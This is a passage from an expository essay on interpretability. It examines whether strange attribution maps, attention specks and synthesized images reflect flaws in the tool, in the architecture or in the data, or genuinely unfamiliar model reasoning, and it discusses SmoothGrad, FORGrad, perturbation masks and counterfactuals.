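# Telling method artifacts from unfamiliar model reasoning in interpretability results

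## What a strange explanation can mean

Interpretability tools describe how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs in a form people can follow, such as a picture, a label, or a list of important words. Sometimes the description makes no sense to the person reading it. The tool may have introduced an error, or it may have correctly described a network that works in a way nobody expected. These two cases are hard to tell apart because there is usually no second, trusted description of the network to check the tool's output against.

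Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a gazelle. The classifier computes a score for every class it knows and answers with the highest-scoring class. To find out which pixels mattered, one can calculate how much the gazelle score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. If S<sub>c</sub>(x) is the score of class c for the image x, this calculation is the gradient M<sub>c</sub>(x) = ∂S<sub>c</sub>(x)/∂x. Plotting its size as brightness gives an *attribution map*, which assigns each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) includes such a map for a gazelle. The bright pixels are scattered over the picture and only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. The paper leaves open why. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the raw gradient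 may be a poor measure of importance.

### The tools

A network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its *activations*. A *feature* is either a property of the input that the model responds to, such as fur or French text, or the internal direction that represents that property, meaning a particular pattern across many activations.

Attribution maps score the parts of one input. An algorithm produces a synthesized image by adjusting pixels until a chosen unit inside the network responds strongly, and people then look at the image for a hint of what the unit detects. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a chosen property from activations, such as whether a noun is plural. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.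 Somebody has to name the items afterwards, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the training rewards an item for being nameable.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model's internal state, made to see its effect. Šekrst and Geld retell a well-known example in which the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

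### Where the strangeness can come from

The dots on the gazelle could have come from the tool, the network's architecture, or something the network learned from its data. They may also seem strange only because the reader was wrong about what a good map looks like.

Smilkov and colleagues had some evidence against the tool. They changed an image gradually, by so little in total that the first and last versions look identical to a person, and the network classified every version correctly. Yet the gradient at a single pixel varied sharply between versions, so a map made from a visually identical photograph could have put its dots elsewhere. The gradient measures exactly how the score would respond to a minuscule change in a pixel, which is narrower than what the reader wanted to know.

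Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values before plotting the saliency map, a common practice that can introduce two errors. If the image format encodes black as zero, a black ball on a white background will always have a value of zero in the map, however much the network relied on it. A sharp edge in the photograph can also appear in the map when the gradient has no edge there. This second error is more worrying because it makes the map look better.

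Architecture turned out to be one cause of strange explanations in a different kind of network, the vision transformer. It cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a *token*, a list of numbers that the layers update in turn. An attention map shows how strongly one extra summary token draws on each patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported that the attention maps of most modern vision transformers have bright specks in plain areas of background. In the network they studied most closely, the specks corresponded to about 2% of the tokens, whose numbers were roughly ten times as large as those of the other tokens.

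A simple classifier could identify a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a speck token's position only 22.8% of the time. Speck tokens held more information about the whole picture: on a dataset of aircraft, a single speck token identified the class in 79.1% of cases, against 17.1% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network finds patches that add nothing to their neighbours and reuses their slots as scratch space. When they trained networks with a few blank tokens added for that purpose, called registers, the specks disappeared. The specks that had looked like a fault in the picture came from a design that gave the network nowhere else to store this information.

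Not every bright speck arises this way, though. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the work on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They confirmed much of it, but also found outsized tokens in small networks, where the original account did not predict them, and bright spots in one model's attention maps that did not correspond to outsized tokens.

Data can produce an absurd-looking map even when the tool and the architecture both work properly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds. In one version of the dataset, they added a coloured square in the upper-left corner that matched the correct label in up to 95% of the training images. Networks trained on these images came to rely on the square, and their accuracy fell once the squares no longer matched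 the labels. A map for such a network should highlight that corner, even though there is no clothing in it. The network has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the data at hand but fails when conditions change. People can see this shortcut, but networks also respond to patterns that people cannot see. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that the model changes its answer. Researchers disagree over whether the patterns behind such changes are noise, real regularities in the data or a by-product of the network's own processing.

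The reader's expectations can also make an accurate map look wrong. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare theirs with, so, like others before them, they judged maps partly by "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. An accurate map of the network with the coloured squares would fail that test. Judging maps by how they look is widespread. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the original papers behind several popular attribution methods. They found that most of the experiments for one method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, served to demonstrate the visual quality of its maps.

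There is evidence that a network can recognise objects well without relying on the same parts of a picture as people do. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared 84 image classifiers with data on which parts of a picture people rely on and how they use them. The more accurate the classifier, the less its strategy resembled the human one. The paper also offers a training method that improves both accuracy and resemblance to the human strategy, so the gap is not inevitable, but there is little reason to expect a human-looking map from an ordinary high-scoring network.

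### Artifacts, and two instruments in a row

The scattered dots on the gazelle are the same each time the same network processes the same photograph. People who work with attribution maps tend to call such dots noise, but they aren't noise in the strict sense, because noise varies from one measurement to the next and averaging repeated measurements reduces it.

An *artifact* is a systematic, repeatable pattern created by the interaction of an instrument with what it measures. Averaging does not remove it, and more observation alone does not explain it. The Doppler effect is a familiar example. As a passing train's horn sounds, its pitch seems to drop, although the horn's note stays the same. The drop comes from the train's motion relative to the listener, and it happens with every train. A listener who doesn't know this will wrongly conclude that the horn changes its note, but one who does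 can work out the train's speed from the change in pitch, much as weather radar measures the speed of approaching rain. An artifact can therefore carry good information if we know how it arises.

A *tool artifact* is something the interpretability method adds that has no counterpart in the model's computation. One example is the edge that leaks from the photograph into the map. The specks in vision transformers are not tool artifacts, although Darcet and colleagues call them artifacts. Both usages make sense once we count the instruments involved.

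An interpretability result involves two instruments. The first is the network, which takes in light values and gives a reading, such as "gazelle". The second is the interpretability tool, which takes readings of the network. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) treats the network as an instrument and notes where the comparison is weak. A thermometer measures a quantity whose definition does not depend on that particular thermometer, whereas a learned model may settle on any of several acceptable ways of turning raw observations into readings. There is therefore no independent standard for what the inside of the network should look like.

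The essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* quotes a passage in which Olah, one of the founders of interpretability, compares a neural network to a telescope. Viewers stop noticing a good telescope, he wrote, but they easily see a scratch on one of its lenses. If they look through two telescopes lined up, they still see the scratch but can't tell which telescope has it.

When an artifact comes from the network itself, a tool that shows it is accurate. A speck in an empty patch of sky doesn't mark anything of interest in the photograph, but it correctly shows that the network keeps something in that slot. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed this by intervention in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. They traced the specks in one vision transformer to a handful of neurons, fewer than ten of which were consistently and strongly active wherever a speck was about to form.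 By editing the activations of such neurons, they could move the specks anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart. Silencing the neurons reduced the network's image classification accuracy by about 20%, while moving the specks to a blank token outside the image left accuracy unchanged and produced clean attention maps.

The network needs the specks, but they don't have to be inside the image. A tool that filtered them out to make the map tidier would have hidden a working part of the network. Jiang and colleagues instead got a tidy map by changing the network, and the new map accurately represents the changed network.

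### Looking right and being right

An explanation may seem strange because of the reader's expectations, so the reader's judgement cannot settle whether it matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop confusing two properties that earlier work had named. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it matches what the model computes, and it can have either property without the other. They argued for keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

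Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that explanations can help people make better decisions without describing the model's reasoning. Imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random nouns and verbs. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) makes the same complaint about the field as a whole,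 that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence.

In the experiment with the coloured squares, Dembinsky and colleagues trained some of their networks with a penalty whenever the attribution map strayed from the item of clothing. The penalty mostly improved how the maps looked. Their agreement with the outline of the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Showing the network the clothing without its surroundings during training, with no penalty on the maps, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

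Strangeness is not a reason to trust a map. The map that highlights the corner is strange and faithful, but a broken program that prints random pixels also produces strange maps. Whether a map makes sense to people is therefore only weak evidence of whether it is faithful.

Plausibility may still be weak evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared the two in explanations that language models wrote for their own answers, using GPT-4o to score plausibility and interventions on activations to measure faithfulness. The two scores rose together. However, the sample was small, a limitation noted in the paper, and larger models explained better in general, which may account for a good part of the correlation. Such a correlation would help in choosing between models, but it is not much use for judging a single puzzling map.

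There is less agreement about what should replace a reader's impression as the test of an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers to similar questions, as a faithful one should. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions, since nobody observes the decision process directly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that existing criteria rank the same explanations differently. Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it makes more sense to ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind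 of input.

### How unfamiliar can a model be?

Suppose a strange result survives the tests, and the pattern really is in the network. It may still be strange to very different degrees.

Often the network encodes a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) mentions language models that place the days of the week on a circle in their activations and use the circle for calendar arithmetic. Someone who inspects the numbers one at a time may recognise nothing, but the circle is easy to understand once it is plotted, because the days of the week are already familiar.

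A network may also have found a *pattern that people could learn but had not noticed*. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers extracted ideas from it that were new to four top grandmasters, then taught the grandmasters to use them. Hewitt and colleagues also cite the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. They say that the general idea behind the move, if there was one, is still not understood, so it may be something that people could learn but nobody yet knows how to teach.

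The most radical possibility is an *alien concept*, a distinction that a model uses and for which people have no adequate concept. Pierucci and colleagues propose a research programme to look for alien concepts in language models, though their examples are so far hypothetical. They distinguish this from looser uses of "alien", because a system can be far more capable than people, or have very different goals, and still use concepts that people could grasp.

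People disagree about how common alien concepts will be, and most of the views on record are forecasts. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because stronger models would form cleaner concepts. Beyond that level, he expected them to become harder to interpret again, because their concepts would stay clean but no longer be human ones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives a "best guess" that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic and mostly expects AI to divide up the world in a fundamentally alien way, at least where it matters.

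Hewitt and colleagues would separate these grades less sharply, because they doubt that even the concepts humans and models appear to share are quite the same. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a single unit in a language model tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because the old one makes it easy for people to assume that the model's concept of sentiment matches their own and to stop looking for differences.

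How unfamiliar a concept is also depends on what people know, so it can change while the network stays the same. AlphaZero's chess ideas were beyond human play until grandmasters learned them. Before anyone has studied them, a circular representation nobody has plotted, a chess idea nobody has learned, a truly alien concept and a tool artifact can all look like a feature that responds reliably to something but that nobody can name.

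## How image tools remove fine detail from explanations

Most methods for cleaning up an attribution map assume that a good explanation is smooth, meaning that if one pixel matters, its neighbours probably matter too. An assumption like this, built into a method, about what explanations look like is a *tool's prior*. It may be correct, but a tool that can only return smooth maps will return one even for a network that relies on scattered pixels, and readers can't tell from the map alone whether the network does.

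A program computes the raw gradient behind the gazelle's dots by working backwards through the network from the class score to the pixels. It uses no smoothness prior, so nothing makes neighbouring pixels agree. But very different pictures can have the same gradient. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every picture, so a gazelle and an empty field get the same map. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used this case to argue that the gradient does not show which regions of a particular picture mattered. The gradient can also miss an important feature once the score has levelled off, because a tiny change in the feature no longer affects the score.

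Some of the scattered dots in a saliency map fall on pixels that are useless for classification. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced a corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random noise. The corner could not help a network tell the classes apart, yet the trained network's gradient there was not zero. Kim and colleagues called such maps untruthful. That seems right if the map is meant to show useful evidence, but the score does respond to the corner, as the nonzero gradient indicates. They cautioned that their result does not make every scattered dot irrelevant.

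### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad to remove the dots. It adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map, repeats this about 50 times and averages the maps. They intended the averaging to remove the sharp fluctuations they had found in the gradient. They chose the amount of noise by eye, and 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values generally gave the best-looking maps.

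The average has an exact meaning. Write f for the class score and ε for a random noise image whose pixels have standard deviation σ. With enough samples, SmoothGrad computes E[∇f(x + ε)], where E stands for the average over the noise. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = ∇f<sub>σ</sub>(x).

The function f<sub>σ</sub> is a blurred version of f. Its value for a picture is the average score f gives to all the noisy copies of that picture. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proved that SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient of f<sub>σ</sub> at any noise level σ. SmoothGrad therefore describes a different model from the one that was trained and used to classify the photograph. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that as σ shrinks to zero, the blurred model turns back into f and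 SmoothGrad into the raw gradient.

The substitution is harmless for a function of one pixel such as f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The sine term adds a ripple that never moves the score by more than 0.01 but makes the gradient swing between −9 and 11. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 averages the ripple away almost completely, and SmoothGrad returns 1, which describes the score's behavior much better. But suppose a network adds up such ripples over 50,000 pixels. Changing each pixel by less than 0.004 could then raise the score by hundreds of points. The blurred model lacks this sensitivity, so its gradient would not reveal that the original has it.

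Smoothing also makes maps more stable. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues showed that, for any network whose score stays between −F and F, the SmoothGrad maps of two pictures differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the pictures, where σ is the noise level. Two similar photographs may therefore get similar maps because of the chosen noise level rather than because the network treats them alike.

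The noise level σ also affects what the map contains. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) split the score into slow and fast variations as pixel values change. Taking the gradient exaggerates the fast variations, while adding noise suppresses them. If SmoothGrad squares the gradients before averaging, a variation of frequency ω gets the weight ω²e<sup>−8π²σ²ω²</sup>. This weight peaks at ω = 1/(2√2πσ), so doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map emphasises. They proved that changing only σ can produce maps that contradict one another, and warned against adjusting it until the map shows what one expects.

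SmoothGrad can introduce noise of its own. The random values it adds to the input image push some pixels outside the range that real images can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that nearly all SmoothGrad maps contain noise from this source, in proportions of up to 12.62%.

### Fine detail in the score and in the picture

"High frequency" has two meanings in this literature. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes *response frequency*, how fast a network's output changes as its input changes, from *image frequency*, how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. SmoothGrad blurs only the response, whereas other tools blur the map itself by averaging the scores of neighbouring pixels.

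A row of four pixels is enough to show what the second kind of blurring can do. Here each pair of neighbours, pixels 1 and 2 and pixels 3 and 4, shares its average:

| Class score | Gradient | After averaging neighbours | After SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| 2(x₁ + x₃) | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

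The first model responds only to contrast between neighbours, and averaging erases its explanation. The second ignores pixels 2 and 4, but averaging gives them as much credit as the pixels it uses. After averaging, its map is identical to that of the third model, which uses all four pixels equally. Brightening pixel 2 would distinguish these two models, because only the third model's score would rise.

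SmoothGrad doesn't change any of the three gradients because the scores are linear, so each gradient is the same at every input. A fine pattern in a map can therefore survive SmoothGrad even if the other kind of smoothing removes it.

### FORGrad and the grain from pooling

FORGrad is a filter of the second kind. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues developed it in *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024) after comparing two families of attribution methods. White-box methods use the network's gradient, while black-box methods only alter the picture and observe the output. They separated each attribution map into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, and averaged the results over 1,000 images. White-box maps contained more fine detail, which came from the gradient.

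They then followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and found that the amount of fine detail rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. These layers shrink the grid of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small block. On the way back, the position of that value receives the block's whole gradient, and the other positions receive zero. If the gradient for a block of four is g, the positions might receive (g, 0, 0, 0), whereas average pooling, which keeps the mean of the block, would give each position g/4.

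An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same trend, so training had not produced it. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the fine detail fell sharply. They found a similar pattern in VGG16, an older network. Moving its pooling window one position at a time, instead of two or four, also reduced the detail. Some detail remained even with average pooling, possibly from other layers that skip positions.

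This is good evidence that the architecture causes much of the grain, so a grainy map is a poor reason to think that a network has learned to use fine patterns. But the grain is not a tool artifact. Those zeros are correct, because a small change to a value that isn't the largest in its max-pooling block has no effect on the layers above. The grain in a trained network may still be informative even though an untrained network has grain too, because the pooling layers can impose a grid while training determines which positions on it affect the answer.

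Muzellec and colleagues argued more directly that the fine detail is uninformative. A gradient should predict how a small change ε to the picture changes the output, through the approximation f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x). They removed more and more fine detail from the gradient and measured the prediction error, which stayed close to that of the full gradient. The error was much larger when they shuffled the gradient, set it to zero or replaced it with noise. They found a similar result on two newer networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer.

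How convincing this is depends on the steps in the test. In the first four-pixel model, the filtered gradient is zero. If all four pixels brighten by t, the score does not change, as the filtered gradient predicts. If they change by (t, −t, t, −t), the score rises by 4t, but the filtered gradient still predicts no change. A small average error shows that the filter works well for most of the steps in the test, but the discarded detail may still matter a great deal in particular directions, such as those an adversarial example would use.

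### Whether the scores reward smoothness

FORGrad chooses how much detail to remove by trying different cut-offs and keeping the one with the best average score on 1,280 photographs. Muzellec and colleagues call this score faithfulness and calculate it by subtracting the result of a deletion test from that of an insertion test. *Insertion* adds pixels to a blank picture in order of attribution, so a good map should make the network's confidence rise quickly. *Deletion* removes pixels in the same order, and confidence should fall quickly.

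On a separate set of 1,280 photographs, filtering raised ResNet50's score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the raw gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. The best black-box method, RISE, scored 0.41 but took about 13 times as long as filtered SmoothGrad. Filtering did not improve two methods that average squared gradients or measure their variance. For the vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, filtering raised the raw gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10.

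Insertion may favour smooth maps whatever the network does. A smooth map inserts a connected patch, such as a whole ear, while a scattered map inserts isolated dots that resemble nothing in the training data. Muzellec and colleagues checked for this bias by scoring random maps. Some had a smooth blob in a random place, and others had the blob's pixels scattered over the picture.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
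|---|---|---|---|
| Random smooth blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
| Same pixels, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |
| Raw gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |

The combined score slightly favours the scattered maps, so it does not always reward smoothness. Scattered maps do much better on deletion, where they damage the whole picture, but smooth blobs do slightly better on insertion. The insertion advantage could be much larger for a blob on the object, where a connected patch shows something recognisable. This control cannot rule that out, because randomly placed blobs often miss the object.

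When Muzellec and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from random noise instead of a blank picture, filtering raised the raw gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. SmoothGrad's insertion score rose from 0.31 to 0.34 and its deletion score stayed the same. The gain came only from insertion, the half of the test that smooth maps could plausibly exploit, which gives some reason to suspect that they did. The gain may still reflect a better explanation. But FORGrad sets its cut-off to maximise this same score, so the score is weak evidence that the network ignores what the filter removed. Muzellec and colleagues note that finding suitable measures is an open problem.

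### Detail that networks use and people miss

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) found direct evidence that image networks respond to detail people barely see. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, they split CIFAR-10 images into a coarse part and a fine part. To a person, the coarse part looks almost identical to the original and the fine part is nearly unrecognisable. Yet for eight images in the paper, a trained network classified the fine part correctly and the coarse part wrongly. A smooth map of one of these decisions would highlight the part of the image that a person sees, even though the network's answer depended on the other part.

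Eight selected images show that this can happen, but not how often. In another experiment in the same work, however, fine detail alone seems to have been a poor basis for classification. Networks trained only on the coarse parts of images reached 62% to 77% accuracy on ordinary test images, depending on where the coarse and fine parts were split. Those trained only on the fine parts reached between 9% and 20%, where guessing would give 10%. Their scores were probably lowered by test images quite unlike their training images, but networks trained on whole images also learned the coarse patterns first.

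How much a network uses fine detail also depends on its training. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that mixing pairs of training images made networks pick up more fine detail. Training on adversarial examples made them less sensitive to the finest detail, but also somewhat less accurate. A filter with one fixed cut-off could therefore suit one network and remove real evidence from another. Researchers have since asked whether such fine patterns are *non-robust features*, which predict the label but which a tiny change to the input can reverse.

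Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that grainy gradients often reflect sharp changes in the network's own response. Many image networks use the *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. The researchers trained networks that differed only in how much they had rounded this corner. Rounder corners gave smoother raw gradient maps on four datasets, with ten repetitions on each. They also argue theoretically that a sharper response produces finer grain in the map, as long as neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. This argument relies on a simplified theory of very wide networks, so the experiments matter more here.

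The researchers describe smoothing after training as a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness. A method such as SmoothGrad explains a smoother substitute for the network, and the *explanation gap* is the squared difference between the gradients of the network and its substitute. Many methods never construct the substitute, so the researchers estimate the gap from the change in a map's average frequency. On one ReLU network, the raw gradient had an average frequency of 0.390, in their units. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, an estimated gap of 0.104. A network trained with rounded corners on its ReLUs had a raw gradient at 0.202, with no gap.

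That zero follows from the definition, which takes the raw gradient as the standard. The estimate also doesn't measure where the detail is, so a method could move every dot to the wrong place and still have no gap. The more useful result is that training a simpler network can produce a simpler map. The clean map then describes the network people use, as with the register tokens that removed specks from vision transformers.

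The dots may even accurately reflect one network and still reveal very little about photographs. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting weights and the random choices during training. All 30 had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradient maps differed greatly. For one picture of a golf ball, the highlighted areas hardly overlapped. Across the test images, the variation between networks was about 70% larger than their shared average map. SmoothGrad helped only a little. Of the methods compared, only Grad-CAM, which works on the coarse activations of late layers, produced maps with more shared signal than variation.

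Averaging the maps of 30 networks gives a cleaner and more repeatable map. This is useful to a medical researcher who wants to know which parts of a tissue image generally predict a patient's outcome. But someone auditing the one network a hospital uses needs that network's own map, including any oddities the other 29 don't share.

### Smooth masks

Fong and Vedaldi took a different route from gradient maps. They looked for the smallest part of an image whose removal makes the network stop recognising the object. Their method gives each pixel a mask value m between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). It deletes by blurring, by adding noise or by painting over with a constant colour. The program then adjusts the mask to minimise

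λ₁ × (area deleted) + λ₂ × (roughness of the mask) + (remaining class score).

The roughness term adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi introduced it because simpler versions of the search failed. In one example, the mask contained intricate swirls along the rim of a cup that fooled the network without removing the cup. In another, it left a pole in place and put sharp marks in the sky. They also shifted the mask slightly at random during the search and built it on a coarse 28-by-28 grid, where each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels of the photograph. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these measures as a way to prevent adversarial solutions and as key to making the results visually compelling.

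Fong and Vedaldi had a sensible reason for these measures, since they wanted to know how the network behaves on ordinary photographs, which don't contain swirls designed to fool it. They also acknowledged that such artifacts "explain part of the network behavior". But the same measures exclude fine detail in the original photograph. For the four-pixel model that uses only pixels 1 and 3, the exact mask deletes those two pixels and has a penalty of 2λ₁ for area plus 3λ₂ for its three changes between neighbours. Deleting all four pixels has a penalty of 4λ₁ for area and none for roughness. Once λ₂ exceeds λ₁, the on-or-off mask with the lowest penalty that removes both useful pixels covers the whole row. Fong and Vedaldi usually set λ₂ to 100 times λ₁, though their masks could also take values between 0 and 1, which reduces the penalty for gradual changes.

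Masks have an advantage over gradient maps because anyone can apply a mask and see how the network's output changes. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the network's confidence in "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper cannot have been essential. Blurring a box suggested by the learned mask lowered the confidence substantially. Such a test can confirm that a region matters, but not that every pixel inside it does. A later version of the method, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises, fixes the area of the mask in advance. This removes the need to choose λ₁, but it doesn't show whether the relevant pixels form a connected region.

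### Images made to excite a unit

The choice of prior matters even more when a program makes an image from scratch to show what a unit inside the network detects. Such methods search for the image x that maximises

a(x) + λN(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation, N(x) measures how natural the image looks and λ sets how much naturalness counts. Some methods impose naturalness as a fixed rule instead of a term in a sum, with much the same purpose.

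With λ at zero, the search tends to produce dense, fine patterns that people cannot interpret. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared several remedies, including penalising fine detail, shifting the image at random during the search and using a model of natural images. They warned that a strong prior can make it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network. Muzellec and colleagues link their finding to a checkerboard pattern reported in that paper.

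Overlapping windows can produce a checkerboard pattern. If a layer processes three pixels at a time and moves two pixels at each step, its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 are each in two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 are each in only one. Even if the layer gives every pixel equal weight, the gradient is twice as large at every second pixel. A search that follows this gradient can add a grid to the image that doesn't reflect anything the network learned.

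Removing every grid pattern would be a mistake, though, because a unit may really detect one. Suppose a unit's activation is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the search maximizes this activation minus λ times the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Below λ = ½, the best image is (1, 0, 1, 0), the stripes that activate the unit most. Between ½ and 1, the best images have a single edge, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and the unit looks like an edge detector. Above 1, the best image is one flat shade. The unit stays the same, so only λ changes what it appears to detect.

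Stronger priors can produce much more attractive images. MACO, a method from Fel and colleagues (2023), fixes the strength of each image frequency at its average in natural photographs and lets the search change only how the waves line up. This keeps the image from filling with fine noise, but the amount of fine detail comes from the photographs and carries no information about the unit. Woerl and colleagues got cleaner images by averaging gradients from 20 separately trained networks during the search. The resulting images show what those networks have in common and may leave out something that only one of them detects.

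Natural-looking synthesized images can also give a seriously wrong idea of how a network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, altered networks so that their synthesized images showed arbitrary pictures while their behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. They also found that synthesized images and photographs follow largely different paths through an unaltered network. A synthesized image therefore only suggests what a unit does with photographs, and researchers need to check that suggestion on photographs.

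### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to an input that would have changed the answer. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, quote an example in which a bank refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have agreed at £45,000. For an image classifier, the counterfactual might be the same bird with a longer beak. An adversarial example is also a small change that alters the answer, but people usually take it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

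Browne and Swift point out that the two solve the same problem. Given an input x and a different answer y′, find

the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d measures the distance between the two inputs. Nothing in this formula asks for a change that people can understand, and in images the smallest change is often invisible. Stretch the alternating score x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Moving every pixel by one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, alternately up and down, raises the score by almost 200. Brightening the whole picture evenly does not raise it at all.

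To get a visible change, such as a longer beak, researchers have to add a preference for natural images, as they do when searching for the image that most activates a unit. For a given image and network, the strength of that preference can determine whether the search produces a longer beak or an invisible pattern. The swirls on Fong and Vedaldi's cup came from a similar search in which the preference was too weak.

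Browne and Swift think the loan example makes sense as an explanation because income means something to the applicant, whereas the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing. They do not think distance or naturalness fully accounts for the difference. Sandra Wachter and her colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, argued that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances and produced images that were not "possible worlds". Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel can fool a classifier, and that such a change is both small and easy to see. Adversarial images can also work after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera, so they are possible in the real world.

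This is a good objection, and favouring natural images partly answers it by steering the search towards changes that people have words for. That makes the result easier to understand, but not a more accurate description of the network. If lengthening the beak changes the answer, the network is sensitive to the beak or to something that changed along with it. The network may also be sensitive to a pattern people can't see, which a search weighted strongly towards natural images will never find.

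## How sparse dictionaries and verbal descriptions select what is reported

Tools for interpreting language models, like those for image models, favour certain kinds of explanation. A sparse autoencoder favours explanations with few parts, and some tools from 2026 can only produce explanations in words.

### What the sparse autoencoder's objective drops

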